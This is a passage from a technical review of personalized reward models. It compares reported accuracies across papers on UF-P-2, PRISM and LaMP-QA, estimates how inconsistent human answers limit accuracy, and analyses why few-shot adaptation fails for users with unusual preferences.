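On UF-P-2, P-TTT beat the shared model by 25.5 points and MRM beat it by 19.7. MRM's adaptation can therefore change a model's predictions a lot, though it gains little on PRISM.

The shared model scores 50% on UF-P-2 because the two user types disagree on every pair, so any ranking that suits one type is wrong for the other.

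The same disagreement makes adaptation unusually easy. One comparison is enough to identify a user's type if the model can recognize which response is more helpful and which is more honest. P-TTT's 75% is therefore well below what the four comparisons in the support set allow, and its remaining errors must come from misjudging the responses or using the labels badly.

UF-P-4 has four types, so a pair can stay in the dataset even if three of them agree. A shared model can get 75% of the choices right on a pair that divides the types three to one, but only 50% on one that divides them evenly. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, the best possible shared model would score 62.5%. The actual shared model scored 58%, and P-TTT's lead shrank to 5.6 points.

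Real people agree more often than the user types in UF-P-2. If we ignore what a prompt reveals about its writer, a shared model can't be right more often than people side with the majority. The shared model is right 64.2% of the time on PRISM, so people there must side with the majority at least that often.

Adaptation raises overall accuracy less when users agree on most comparisons. Suppose 10% of comparisons divide users as sharply as UF-P-2 does, everyone agrees on the rest, and adaptation affects only the divisive ones. A method that gains 25.5 points on the divisive comparisons would then gain 2.6 points overall. The small average gains on real data could therefore come from large gains on a few questions. To find out, researchers could report accuracy separately for pairs on which the shared model is unsure.

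### Why results on UF-P-2 conflict

Kim and Kim report that shared models score about 62% on UF-P-2, 12 points higher than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The two papers' setups differ in several ways.

| | Wang and colleagues | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.5B and 1B | 3B and 8B |
| Comparisons from each user | 4 | Up to 8 |
| Training examples, UF-P-2 | 7,516 | 55,636 |
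| Training examples, UF-P-4 | 15,740 | 111,272 |
| Shared reward model, UF-P-2 | 49.9% | 62.3% to 62.6% |
| VPL, UF-P-2 | 50.2% | 62.4% to 62.7% |
| SPL, UF-P-2 | 50.6% to 52.7% | 63.3% to 63.7% |

Larger language models and more training data can't explain the gap, because neither helps a shared model when the two types always disagree. Kim and Kim's test set must therefore include pairs that a shared model can get right, most likely because the two types agree on them or only one type has a preference.

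The dataset sizes support this. Kim and Kim's UF-P-4 has exactly twice as many training and test examples as their UF-P-2. If the types are equally common, each has 27,818 training examples in both datasets, as we would expect if the same pairs went into both. A filter that kept only pairs on which a dataset's own types disagree would keep different pairs for two types than for four, so the counts per type would almost certainly differ. They do differ in Wang and colleagues' data, which has 3,758 training examples per type in UF-P-2 and 3,935 in UF-P-4. Neither paper says whether pairs on which the types agree were removed, so this explanation is an inference.

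It would not take many such pairs. If the types agree on a share a of the pairs, and the shared model predicts a share s of those correctly, its accuracy is

a × s + (1 − a) / 2

An accuracy of 62.3% requires agreement on 25% of the pairs if the model gets all of those right, or on 49% if it gets three-quarters of them right.

SPL's 63% and P-TTT's 75% therefore come from different tests, so we can't use them to rank the two methods. We can still compare methods within each paper. SPL beats the shared model by about 1 point in Kim and Kim's tests and by 1 to 3 points in Wang and colleagues', so it adds little on either version of UF-P-2.

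VPL gains almost nothing in either paper, although it gained 25 points in Poddar and colleagues' original experiments. Pairs on which users agree can't fully explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues' shared model also scores 50%. The training procedure may matter more, especially whether each query comparison appears with several different support sets, which VPL needed in the original experiments.

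Barreto and colleagues tried to reproduce Poddar and colleagues' procedure for known users on UltraFeedback. Their own model, RFM, scored 61.6%, almost the same as the 61.5% Poddar and colleagues had reported for VPL. A large gap between two methods in one paper can therefore disappear under another paper's procedure.

PersonalLLM results vary even more. A shared model scored 48.8% in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 90.5% in Lee and colleagues', which paired each user's favorite response with their least favorite. Readers comparing methods across papers should first check whether the shared models have similar accuracy.

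### How inconsistent answers limit accuracy

Researchers can estimate how far people's inconsistency limits accuracy by asking them to judge some pairs twice. If people repeat their choice a share a of the time, and the two judgments are independent, the highest possible accuracy lies between

a and ½ × (1 + √(2a − 1))

If people repeated 80% of their choices when asked again, the limit on a reward model's accuracy in predicting those choices would be between 80% and 89%. If they repeated 70%, it would be between 70% and 82%. The lower figure in each range applies if people are certain about some pairs and guess on the rest, and the higher one if they are equally inconsistent on all pairs. People who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, which would make these limits too high.

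Inconsistent answers also make differences between models look smaller. Suppose that each recorded choice matches the person's real preference with probability q, and that a model predicts the real preference correctly a share t of the time. Its measured accuracy is

q × t + (1 − q) × (1 − t)

If t rises by one point, measured accuracy rises by only 2q − 1 points. With q = 0.8, MRM's 0.7-point lead on PRISM would correspond to a 1.2-point lead in predicting what people really prefer.

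If people are equally inconsistent on all pairs, their inconsistency can't be hiding a much larger benefit. Measured accuracy can't exceed q, and MRM scored 64.9%, so q must be at least 0.649. Even at that minimum, the measured lead of 0.7 points would correspond to a real lead of about 2.3 points. The hidden benefit could be larger if adaptation helps mainly on the pairs that people judge least consistently.

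The highest accuracy a reward model could reach on PRISM is uncertain. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared simulated users with how consistently people agreed with themselves, but the limit for personalized reward models needs to be measured on the same kind of pairs used to test them. The limit also depends on which pairs researchers keep. Ryan and colleagues dropped PRISM pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10 points on the 100-point scale, which should remove many near-ties. Without a measured limit, we can't tell how much of the remaining 35% error on PRISM a better model could eliminate.

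### From better predictions to better responses

Users benefit from a reward model only through the responses it helps produce. The simplest way to use one is best-of-n, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward.

We can roughly estimate how much a gain in accuracy improves the chosen response. Suppose the model's rewards and the user's real preferences are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The model's accuracy on random pairs is then ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, and the response it ranks highest out of 40 will be, on average, 2.16ρ standard deviations better for the user than a random one. This improvement is 0.93 standard deviations at 64.2% accuracy and 0.97 at 64.9%, so MRM's lead on PRISM would improve the chosen response by only 0.04 standard deviations. At 75.4% accuracy, the improvement over a random response would be 1.55.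 Label noise would make the real figures somewhat higher, but few users would notice a difference as small as 0.04.

Barreto and colleagues ran a best-of-n test with 500 simulated users. Two Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, each generated 20 responses to every prompt in the UltraFeedback test set. RFM, adapted to each user with 30 of their comparisons, picked one response, and a shared model also picked one. The researchers then used the formula that defined the user's tastes to judge which pick was better.

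RFM consistently picked better responses than the shared model, and it won more often as the number of candidates grew. Both results held even though the candidates came from different language models than the training responses. Some of the increase in wins is expected, because two models choosing among only a few responses often pick the same one, which counts as a draw. The simulated users also disagreed much more than PRISM participants seem to, so we can't tell from this test whether a one-point gain on real people would improve the responses they receive.

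Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on LaMP-QA, a set of questions that each come with a list of what the asker wanted the answer to cover. Six language models wrote answers, and three stronger models ranked them using these lists. P-GenRM's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.638 on average, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. Every correlation reported for a single subject area is a value that comparing two rankings of six items can produce, and these values are 0.057 apart. The correlations may therefore rest on a single ranking of the six models in each area, which would make the 0.019 difference very weak evidence that P-GenRM is better.

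A language model with 8 billion parameters trained using P-GenRM's rewards also outperformed models with about 70 billion. Measuring how much of this improvement comes from personalization would require training the same small model with a shared reward model and comparing the two resulting models.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy on pairs predicts the quality of the final responses. They built 2,830 pairs from LaMP-QA questions. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered what the asker wanted and another that avoided it. The researchers then used various reward models for best-of-n and to train language models with reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting responses against the askers' lists.

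Reward models that did well on these pairs also tended to lead to better responses, and the link was stronger than for earlier benchmarks of personalized reward models. The new benchmark had an advantage, though, because the same lists defined both its pairs and the scores for the final responses.

The benchmark does not test few-shot adaptation, because each user supplies only one question and the standard reward models received no information about the user in the main experiments. Gemini 3 Flash still picked the intended answer 72% to 76% of the time. Differences in general quality may explain part of this, since human raters scored the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Adding a user's raw history to a standard reward model made its predictions worse.

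Ma and colleagues also adapted GPO and VPL to this format. In two of the three subject areas, both methods beat a shared model trained from the same 8B Llama model by 6 to 10 points, and in the third they did slightly worse. But a version of Skywork-Reward based on the same Llama model matched or beat both in all three areas without any user information. A gain over a weak shared model may therefore disappear when developers start with a better one.

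Many of the methods in this section have no such evidence about responses. Cai, Wang, Ryan and their colleagues focus on how well their models predict choices. Kim and Kim explain how to train a language model with SPL's rewards, but their experiments measure only prediction. FSPO's study presented personalized responses to real people, but it did not control for the possibility that those responses were better for everyone.

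A best-of-n test with real users would fill this gap. The shared and adapted reward models would be built on the same language model and trained on the same data. Each would pick a response to a user's own prompt, and when the picks differed, the user would choose between them without knowing which model had picked which.

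## Why adaptation fails for people with unusual preferences

Meta-learning lets a reward model adapt to a new user from a few comparisons because the model has already learned what people tend to like. Its initial predictions are wrong for an atypical user, whose preferences were rare or absent among the training users, and a handful of comparisons may not be enough to correct them.

### How much evidence it takes to overcome a prior

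Suppose one number describes how much a user likes detailed answers, with negative values for people who dislike them. Among the training users, this number has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. Before it has any data on a new user, the model uses a Gaussian prior with this mean and variance. Now suppose a new user's true value is −1, and each observation equals that value plus noise with a variance of 1.

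Bayes' rule weights each piece of information by the inverse of its variance, so the prior counts for as much as 1 / 0.25 = 4 observations. If n observations average −1, the estimate is

(4 × 1 + n × (−1)) / (4 + n) = (4 − n) / (4 + n)

The estimate is 0.6 after one observation, 0.33 after two and 0.14 after three. It reaches zero after four, so the model needs a fifth observation to predict that this person prefers less detail. After ten, the estimate is −0.43, less than half the size of the true value.

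Comparisons carry less information than these readings. If the two responses always differ by 1 in detail, then under the Bradley–Terry model this user picks the less detailed one 73% of the time. At that rate, the most probable value falls below zero only at the 18th comparison. Even someone who always picked the less detailed response would need nine comparisons.

The same prior helps typical users. After four observations, the expected squared error for a user whose true value is 1 is 0.06 with the prior and 0.25 without it. For the user at −1, it is 1.06 with the prior and 0.25 without it. Gradient-based methods make a similar trade by keeping each user's model close to the starting weights.

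Part of the problem is the shape of the prior. The Gaussian in the example implies that only about one person in 30,000 has a value of −1 or lower. But suppose that 95% of people are at 1 and 5% are at −1. Their mean is 0.9 and their variance is 0.19, so a Gaussian fitted to them would look much like the one in the example. A prior that represented the two groups separately would give the small group a probability of 74% after two observations averaging −1. The mixture prior in VRF could represent groups this way, but only groups that appeared in training.

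### A predictor that stays biased with unlimited examples

More comparisons eventually overcome a prior. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, describe an error that more comparisons do not remove. They analyze a transformer with one layer of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax step. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ. For a query comparison with the feature difference q, the model predicts a reward gap of

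d̄ᵀUq

Here d̄ is the average feature difference, chosen minus rejected, across the user's examples. The matrix U is learned in training and is the same for every user. It decodes d̄ into an estimate of the user's weights.

As a user supplies more comparisons, d̄ settles at a value that depends on θ. The predictions are right for every query only if Uᵀd̄ = θ. But d̄ levels off as preferences get stronger, and a fixed matrix cannot undo this for every user.

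With a single feature on which the two responses always differ by 1, a user with weight θ picks the response with more of it with probability σ(θ), so d̄ converges to 2σ(θ) − 1. At θ = 1 this is 0.462, and a decoder with U = 2.16 recovers the correct weight. At θ = 4 it is 0.964, and the same decoder estimates the weight as 2.16 × 0.964 = 2.1. The model still favors the response the user is more likely to pick, but gives it a probability of 89% instead of 98%. Because d̄ never exceeds 1, the estimate can never exceed 2.16, however strong the preference.

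Sun and colleagues prove that, in some populations, a bias like this remains for some new users even with unlimited training data and unlimited examples from the new user. Their proof uses the one-feature case, with training users whose weights cover the whole range. Training produces a compromise value of U that is too small for the people with the strongest preferences.

With one feature, the model gets only the probability wrong, but with two it can also predict the wrong winner. Suppose a user's weights are 4 and 1, and each example varied only one feature. A decoder fitted to weights of 1 estimates the user's weights as 2.1 and 1. In a new comparison, one response has 1 less of the first feature and 3 more of the second. Its true reward is 1 lower than the other's (−4 + 3), but the model predicts that it is 0.9 higher (−2.1 + 3). A person who cares unusually strongly about one feature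 could therefore get wrong predictions indefinitely.

### Why the task is not impossible

Sun and colleagues' theorem does not prove their conclusion that adapting to unseen users from binary choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", even for expressive transformers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a user picks A over B with probability p, the reward gap between A and B is ln(p / (1 − p)). Unlimited comparisons would give p, and therefore the gap, for every kind of pair. If the feature differences span every direction, those gaps determine all of the user's weights. In the one-feature example, an average of 0.964 means that p is 0.982, and ln(0.982 / 0.018) gives the correct weight of 4.

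When the differences span every direction, two users with different weights always have different averages d̄, so a nonlinear decoder could recover the weights exactly from d̄ alone. The bias comes from using one fixed linear decoder. Ordinary transformers have nonlinear layers and could learn a better decoder.

A user's choices can show how strongly they prefer one response to another because people contradict themselves more often when they care less. A perfectly consistent user would reveal only the order of the responses, which is enough to pick their favorite but not to measure the size of the gaps.

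### Using response times

Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when they care more. They use a drift-diffusion model from psychology. Evidence drifts toward one response at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random noise, and the person chooses when it reaches a boundary. If we code the two possible choices as +1 and −1, a gap of g gives an average choice of tanh(g/2) and an average time of tanh(g/2) / (2g). Dividing one by the other cancels the part that levels off:

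average choice / average time = 2g

For a gap of 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23, a ratio of 2. For a gap of 4, they are 0.96 and 0.12, a ratio of 8. The ratio is proportional to the gap, so a fixed linear decoder can be right for every user.

The proof averages choices and times over many people who have identical tastes and judge the same pairs. With that many judgments, a developer could calculate the gap from the share of people who picked each response, without timing anyone. Times still help when everyone picks the same response, because the share is then the same for a strong preference and a very strong one. A single user normally judges each pair once, which gives a much noisier ratio. With chatbot responses, users would also spend most of the response time reading. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably.

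### Tests on unfamiliar users

Sun and colleagues tested adaptation by drawing the weights of simulated training users from two clusters and the weights of unfamiliar users from a third. They trained the linear-attention model and GPT-2, an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters.

| Model and data | Familiar users | Unfamiliar users |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
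| Linear attention, choices and times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2, choices and times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

With choices only, accuracy fell by 15 points for the linear model and by 23 for GPT-2. GPT-2 has nonlinear layers, so the linear decoder cannot fully explain the failure. GPT-2 was trained only on users from two clusters and may have learned to identify each user's cluster. Like the Gaussian prior, that would be a wrong assumption for a user from neither cluster.

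Adding response times removed most of the drop but lowered scores for familiar users by 2 to 6 points. The versions with response times also used a different training loss, which may account for some of the change.

The experiment with real people used the choices of 42 participants in an earlier psychology study, who each answered between 60 and 200 questions. Every question offered two pairs of foods, and the participant would receive one food at random from the chosen pair. Sun and colleagues held out a small group of participants as the unfamiliar users and trained GPT-2 on the rest. The model then received 4, 8 or 16 example choices.

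| Data | Users | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Familiar | 60.6% | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| Choices only | Held out | 58.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Choices and times | Familiar | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| Choices and times | Held out | 60.5% | 66.7% | 70.5% |

With 16 examples, using response times cut the accuracy gap between familiar and held-out people from 4.4 points to 0.5. With four examples, it raised accuracy for both groups but did not change the gap.

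This is a mild test of unusual tastes because the model's features were each participant's own ratings of the foods, collected beforehand. A person who hated chocolate therefore posed no difficulty. The model only had to learn how people combine their ratings, such as how much they mind the risk of getting the worse food.

### The worst tenth of PRISM users

To find real users for whom adaptation fails, Cai and colleagues ranked users by accuracy and averaged the scores of the lowest tenth, fifth and half. For new users on PRISM, MRM averaged 37.9% on the lowest tenth, well below the 50% expected from guessing, but still beat every other method they tested on this group. They say the scores are low because existing methods are not designed for diverse or atypical preferences.

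However, when each person has few test comparisons, the model will score badly on some people by luck, and they will land at the bottom of a ranking by score. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 65% for every user and each user has ten test comparisons. The model would get four or fewer right for about 9.5% of users, and its measured accuracy for the worst tenth would average 37%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of test comparisons, with MRM's measured results in the last row.

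| Test comparisons per user | Worst tenth | Worst fifth | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21% | 32% | 46% |
| 9 | 37% | 42% | 53% |
| 10 | 37% | 44% | 53% |
| 22 | 47% | 50% | 57% |
| MRM on PRISM | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |

With ten test comparisons each, users who were all equally easy to predict would reproduce MRM's three results almost exactly.

Cai and colleagues do not state how many test comparisons each person had, so we have to estimate it. They follow the procedure in *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which uses half of each person's data for adaptation and half for testing. *LoRe* reports an average of 3.9 adaptation comparisons per new user, or about one per conversation, so the test sets should be about as large. Lee and colleagues report 9.1 test comparisons per new user in their PRISM experiments, which used a slightly different set of participants and paired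 only the highest-rated and lowest-rated responses. Pairing every response with every other from the same turn would give about 22.

MRM's results rule out the lowest estimate, four test comparisons per user. With that few, accuracy for the worst tenth of users would be 21% or below, because real differences between users can only lower it for a given average accuracy. LoRe beat the shared model by 10 points for new PRISM users in its original experiments but scored below it when Cai, Lee and their colleagues ran it, which is another sign that the original experiments used different test data.

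That leaves roughly 9 to 22 pairs per user. With 9, chance explains the whole result. With 22, chance would lower the worst tenth's accuracy from 65% to 47%, which accounts for 18 of the 27 points. To explain the rest, users' true accuracies would need a standard deviation of about 12 points. Variation that large would be a real problem for some people, and extra comparisons per person could not reduce it. But 22 overlapping pairs contain less information than 22 independent ones. Four responses form six pairs, and a model that misjudges one response can get three of them wrong. Chance could therefore explain more than 18 points.

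The number of test comparisons also affects how methods rank. SynthesizeMe did worst on the hardest users, which Cai and colleagues attribute to its instability. But to save time, they tested it on only a quarter of each person's test comparisons. With five comparisons each, the lowest-scoring tenth of users would score 28% even if all users were equally predictable.

Averaging over 20 runs doesn't remove this effect. In Cai and colleagues' published code, every run makes a new random split of users and comparisons, and each split has its own unlucky users. A better test would use half of each person's test comparisons to identify the worst-scoring tenth of users, then the other half to measure their accuracy. If those users had only been unlucky, they would score about 65% on the second half.

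Reddit TLDR largely avoids the problem, because each annotator has about 1,875 test comparisons, so luck moves a score by only about a percentage point. Cai and colleagues mention below-chance accuracy only for PRISM, as we would expect if luck were mostly responsible. But Reddit TLDR has just 20 new users, so its worst tenth is two people.

### Unusual tastes and inconsistent answers

A person can be hard to predict because their tastes are unusual or because their answers are inconsistent. Better adaptation helps with unusual tastes but can do little about inconsistency. Any model will average 50% accuracy on someone who answers at random. If a model's true accuracy on a person is well below 50%, the person is consistent and the model has their tastes wrong. Ten test comparisons are too few to tell these two cases apart reliably, because a model has a 17% chance of scoring 30% or lower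 on someone who answers at random.

MRM's training gives extra weight to hard users without distinguishing the causes. For each user in a batch, it multiplies the query loss L by

σ((L − τ) / γ)

The threshold τ separates the harder half of the batch from the easier half, and γ = 0.5 controls how sharply the weight changes around it. If two users have losses of 0.8 and 0.5 and the threshold is halfway between them, their weights are 0.57 and 0.43.

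Accuracy for the worst tenth of new users was 37.9% with this weighting and 37.2% without it. This 0.7-point gain is slightly larger than the 0.4-point gain for new users overall, but it is about as large as the usual variation between splits.

Inconsistent users may be one reason for the small effect. If someone's choices match their real preference only 60% of the time, no model can reduce their average loss below 0.67, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The formula gives these users extra weight because their loss is high, but the extra weight can barely reduce it. A consistent person with an unusual taste might start with a loss of 1.2 that good adaptation could cut to 0.3.

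With eight users per batch, Cai and colleagues moved the threshold to emphasize the hardest tenth of users instead of the hardest half. Accuracy fell overall, as well as for the worst tenth and the worst fifth of users. Raising the batch size from two users to eight improved accuracy for the worst tenth but lowered the overall average.

Weighting users by how much their loss can still fall might work better. Developers could estimate this by asking people to judge a few pairs twice, or by checking whether accuracy for a user rises as the support set grows. If accuracy rises, the person has stable tastes that the model is still learning.

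### Minority users in recommender systems

Recommender-systems researchers ran into this problem earlier. *Personalized Adaptive Meta Learning for Cold-start User Preference Prediction* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2020) argues that MAML favors the majority, and proves it for the case of two groups of users and a squared-error loss.

Suppose that 90% of users have a taste of 1 and 10% have a taste of −1. The best starting point for MAML is the population average, 0.8. One gradient step of size 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.84 for a majority user and to 0.44 for a minority user. The squared error is 0.03 for the majority user and 2.07 for the minority user, about 81 times as large. In this setting, the ratio of the squared errors is always the square of the ratio of the group sizes, here 9².

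A single step of size 0.5 would recover the true tastes of both kinds of user, but only because the gradient in this example contains no noise. With a few noisy comparisons, such a large step would overfit. Yu and colleagues propose choosing the step size from each user's profile, so that the model can move further from its starting point for minority users.

They tested this on film ratings from MovieLens. Users with more than two common profile characteristics, such as a common age group or occupation, counted as "major", and the remaining 35% as "minor". The table gives each group's mean squared error (lower is better).

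| Method | Major users | Minor users |
|---|---|---|
| MAML-based recommender | 1.413 | 1.506 |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning for each user | 1.288 | 1.340 |
| Personal step sizes | 1.471 | 1.569 |
| Personal step sizes, guided by similar users | 1.284 | 1.382 |
| Personal step sizes, with a penalty | 1.194 | 1.236 |

The penalty grows with the step size and with the square of the user's gradient. It seems to account for most of the improvement, because personal step sizes alone made predictions worse for both groups. The version with the penalty cut the gap between the groups to 0.042, compared with 0.093 for the MAML recommender and 0.098 for the version guided by similar users, although Yu and colleagues write that the latter treated the groups most equally. Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning also left a smaller gap than MAML, with lower errors for both groups.

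The gap was small to begin with, since errors of 1.413 and 1.506 correspond to typical misses of 1.19 and 1.23 stars on a five-star scale. The groups are also based on demographics rather than taste. Somebody with a common age, gender and occupation can have very unusual taste in films, and a step size based on their demographic profile would not help them.

### When to fall back on the shared model

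A system could use the shared reward model whenever it is uncertain about a user. This protects people who have supplied little evidence, since adapting badly can be worse than not adapting, as it was for MRM without meta-learning. But the shared model predicts an atypical user's preferences poorly, so using it brings back the error that adaptation was meant to fix.

Uncertainty is also a poor way to detect atypical users. In the example with the Gaussian prior, the estimate after four observations is 0, although the true value is −1. The estimate's standard deviation has still fallen to 0.35, as it would after any four observations.

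A better signal would be how surprising the evidence is. Under that prior, the average of four observations has an expected value of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. An average of −1 is 2.8 standard deviations away, a gap that would occur by chance in about one in 200 users. A system that detected this could rely less on its prior. If it raised the prior's variance from 0.25 to 4, the same four observations would give an estimate of −0.88 instead of 0.

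The available evidence does not favor falling back to a shared model when a method is uncertain about a user. Lee and colleagues sorted new PRISM users into three groups by how uncertain VRF was about them. VRF was more accurate than the comparison methods in all three groups, so using a shared model for the users it was most uncertain about would probably have lowered accuracy. They also had GPT-5.1 compare the responses each method picked from eight candidates with the shared model's picks, but they report each win rate relative to the lowest one, so readers can't tell whether a method beat the shared model.

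These results may not carry over to people whose tastes were absent from training. The new PRISM users were a random half of the same participants, and Lee and colleagues found that these users were spread across VRF's learned preference types much as the training users were. A harder test would exclude everyone with a particular taste from training and then measure accuracy for those people.

Instead of switching between the shared and adapted models, a system could blend their predictions based on how well each has predicted the user's choices so far. Both models would predict each comparison before the adapted model learned from it. Each model's weight would be proportional to the product of the probabilities it assigned to the user's actual choices. Suppose the shared model typically assigns those choices a probability of 0.55 and the adapted model assigns them 0.65. After ten comparisons,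 the adapted model's weight would be 84%. For an atypical user, the probabilities might be 0.35 and 0.50, and the adapted model's weight would be 97%, even though its predictions are no better than guessing. If the adapted model had overfitted and made confident mistakes, the weight would shift back to the shared model.

Counting correct predictions would be less reliable. If the two models disagree on three of ten comparisons, and the adapted model has a two-thirds chance of being right on each of those three, it would still get fewer predictions right than the other model 26% of the time.

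Blending can only match tastes that the models can represent. If both models keep giving low probabilities to a person's choices, the features probably leave out something the person cares about. More comparisons will not fix that, but the system could ask the person directly what they want, and developers could recruit training users who share the taste.
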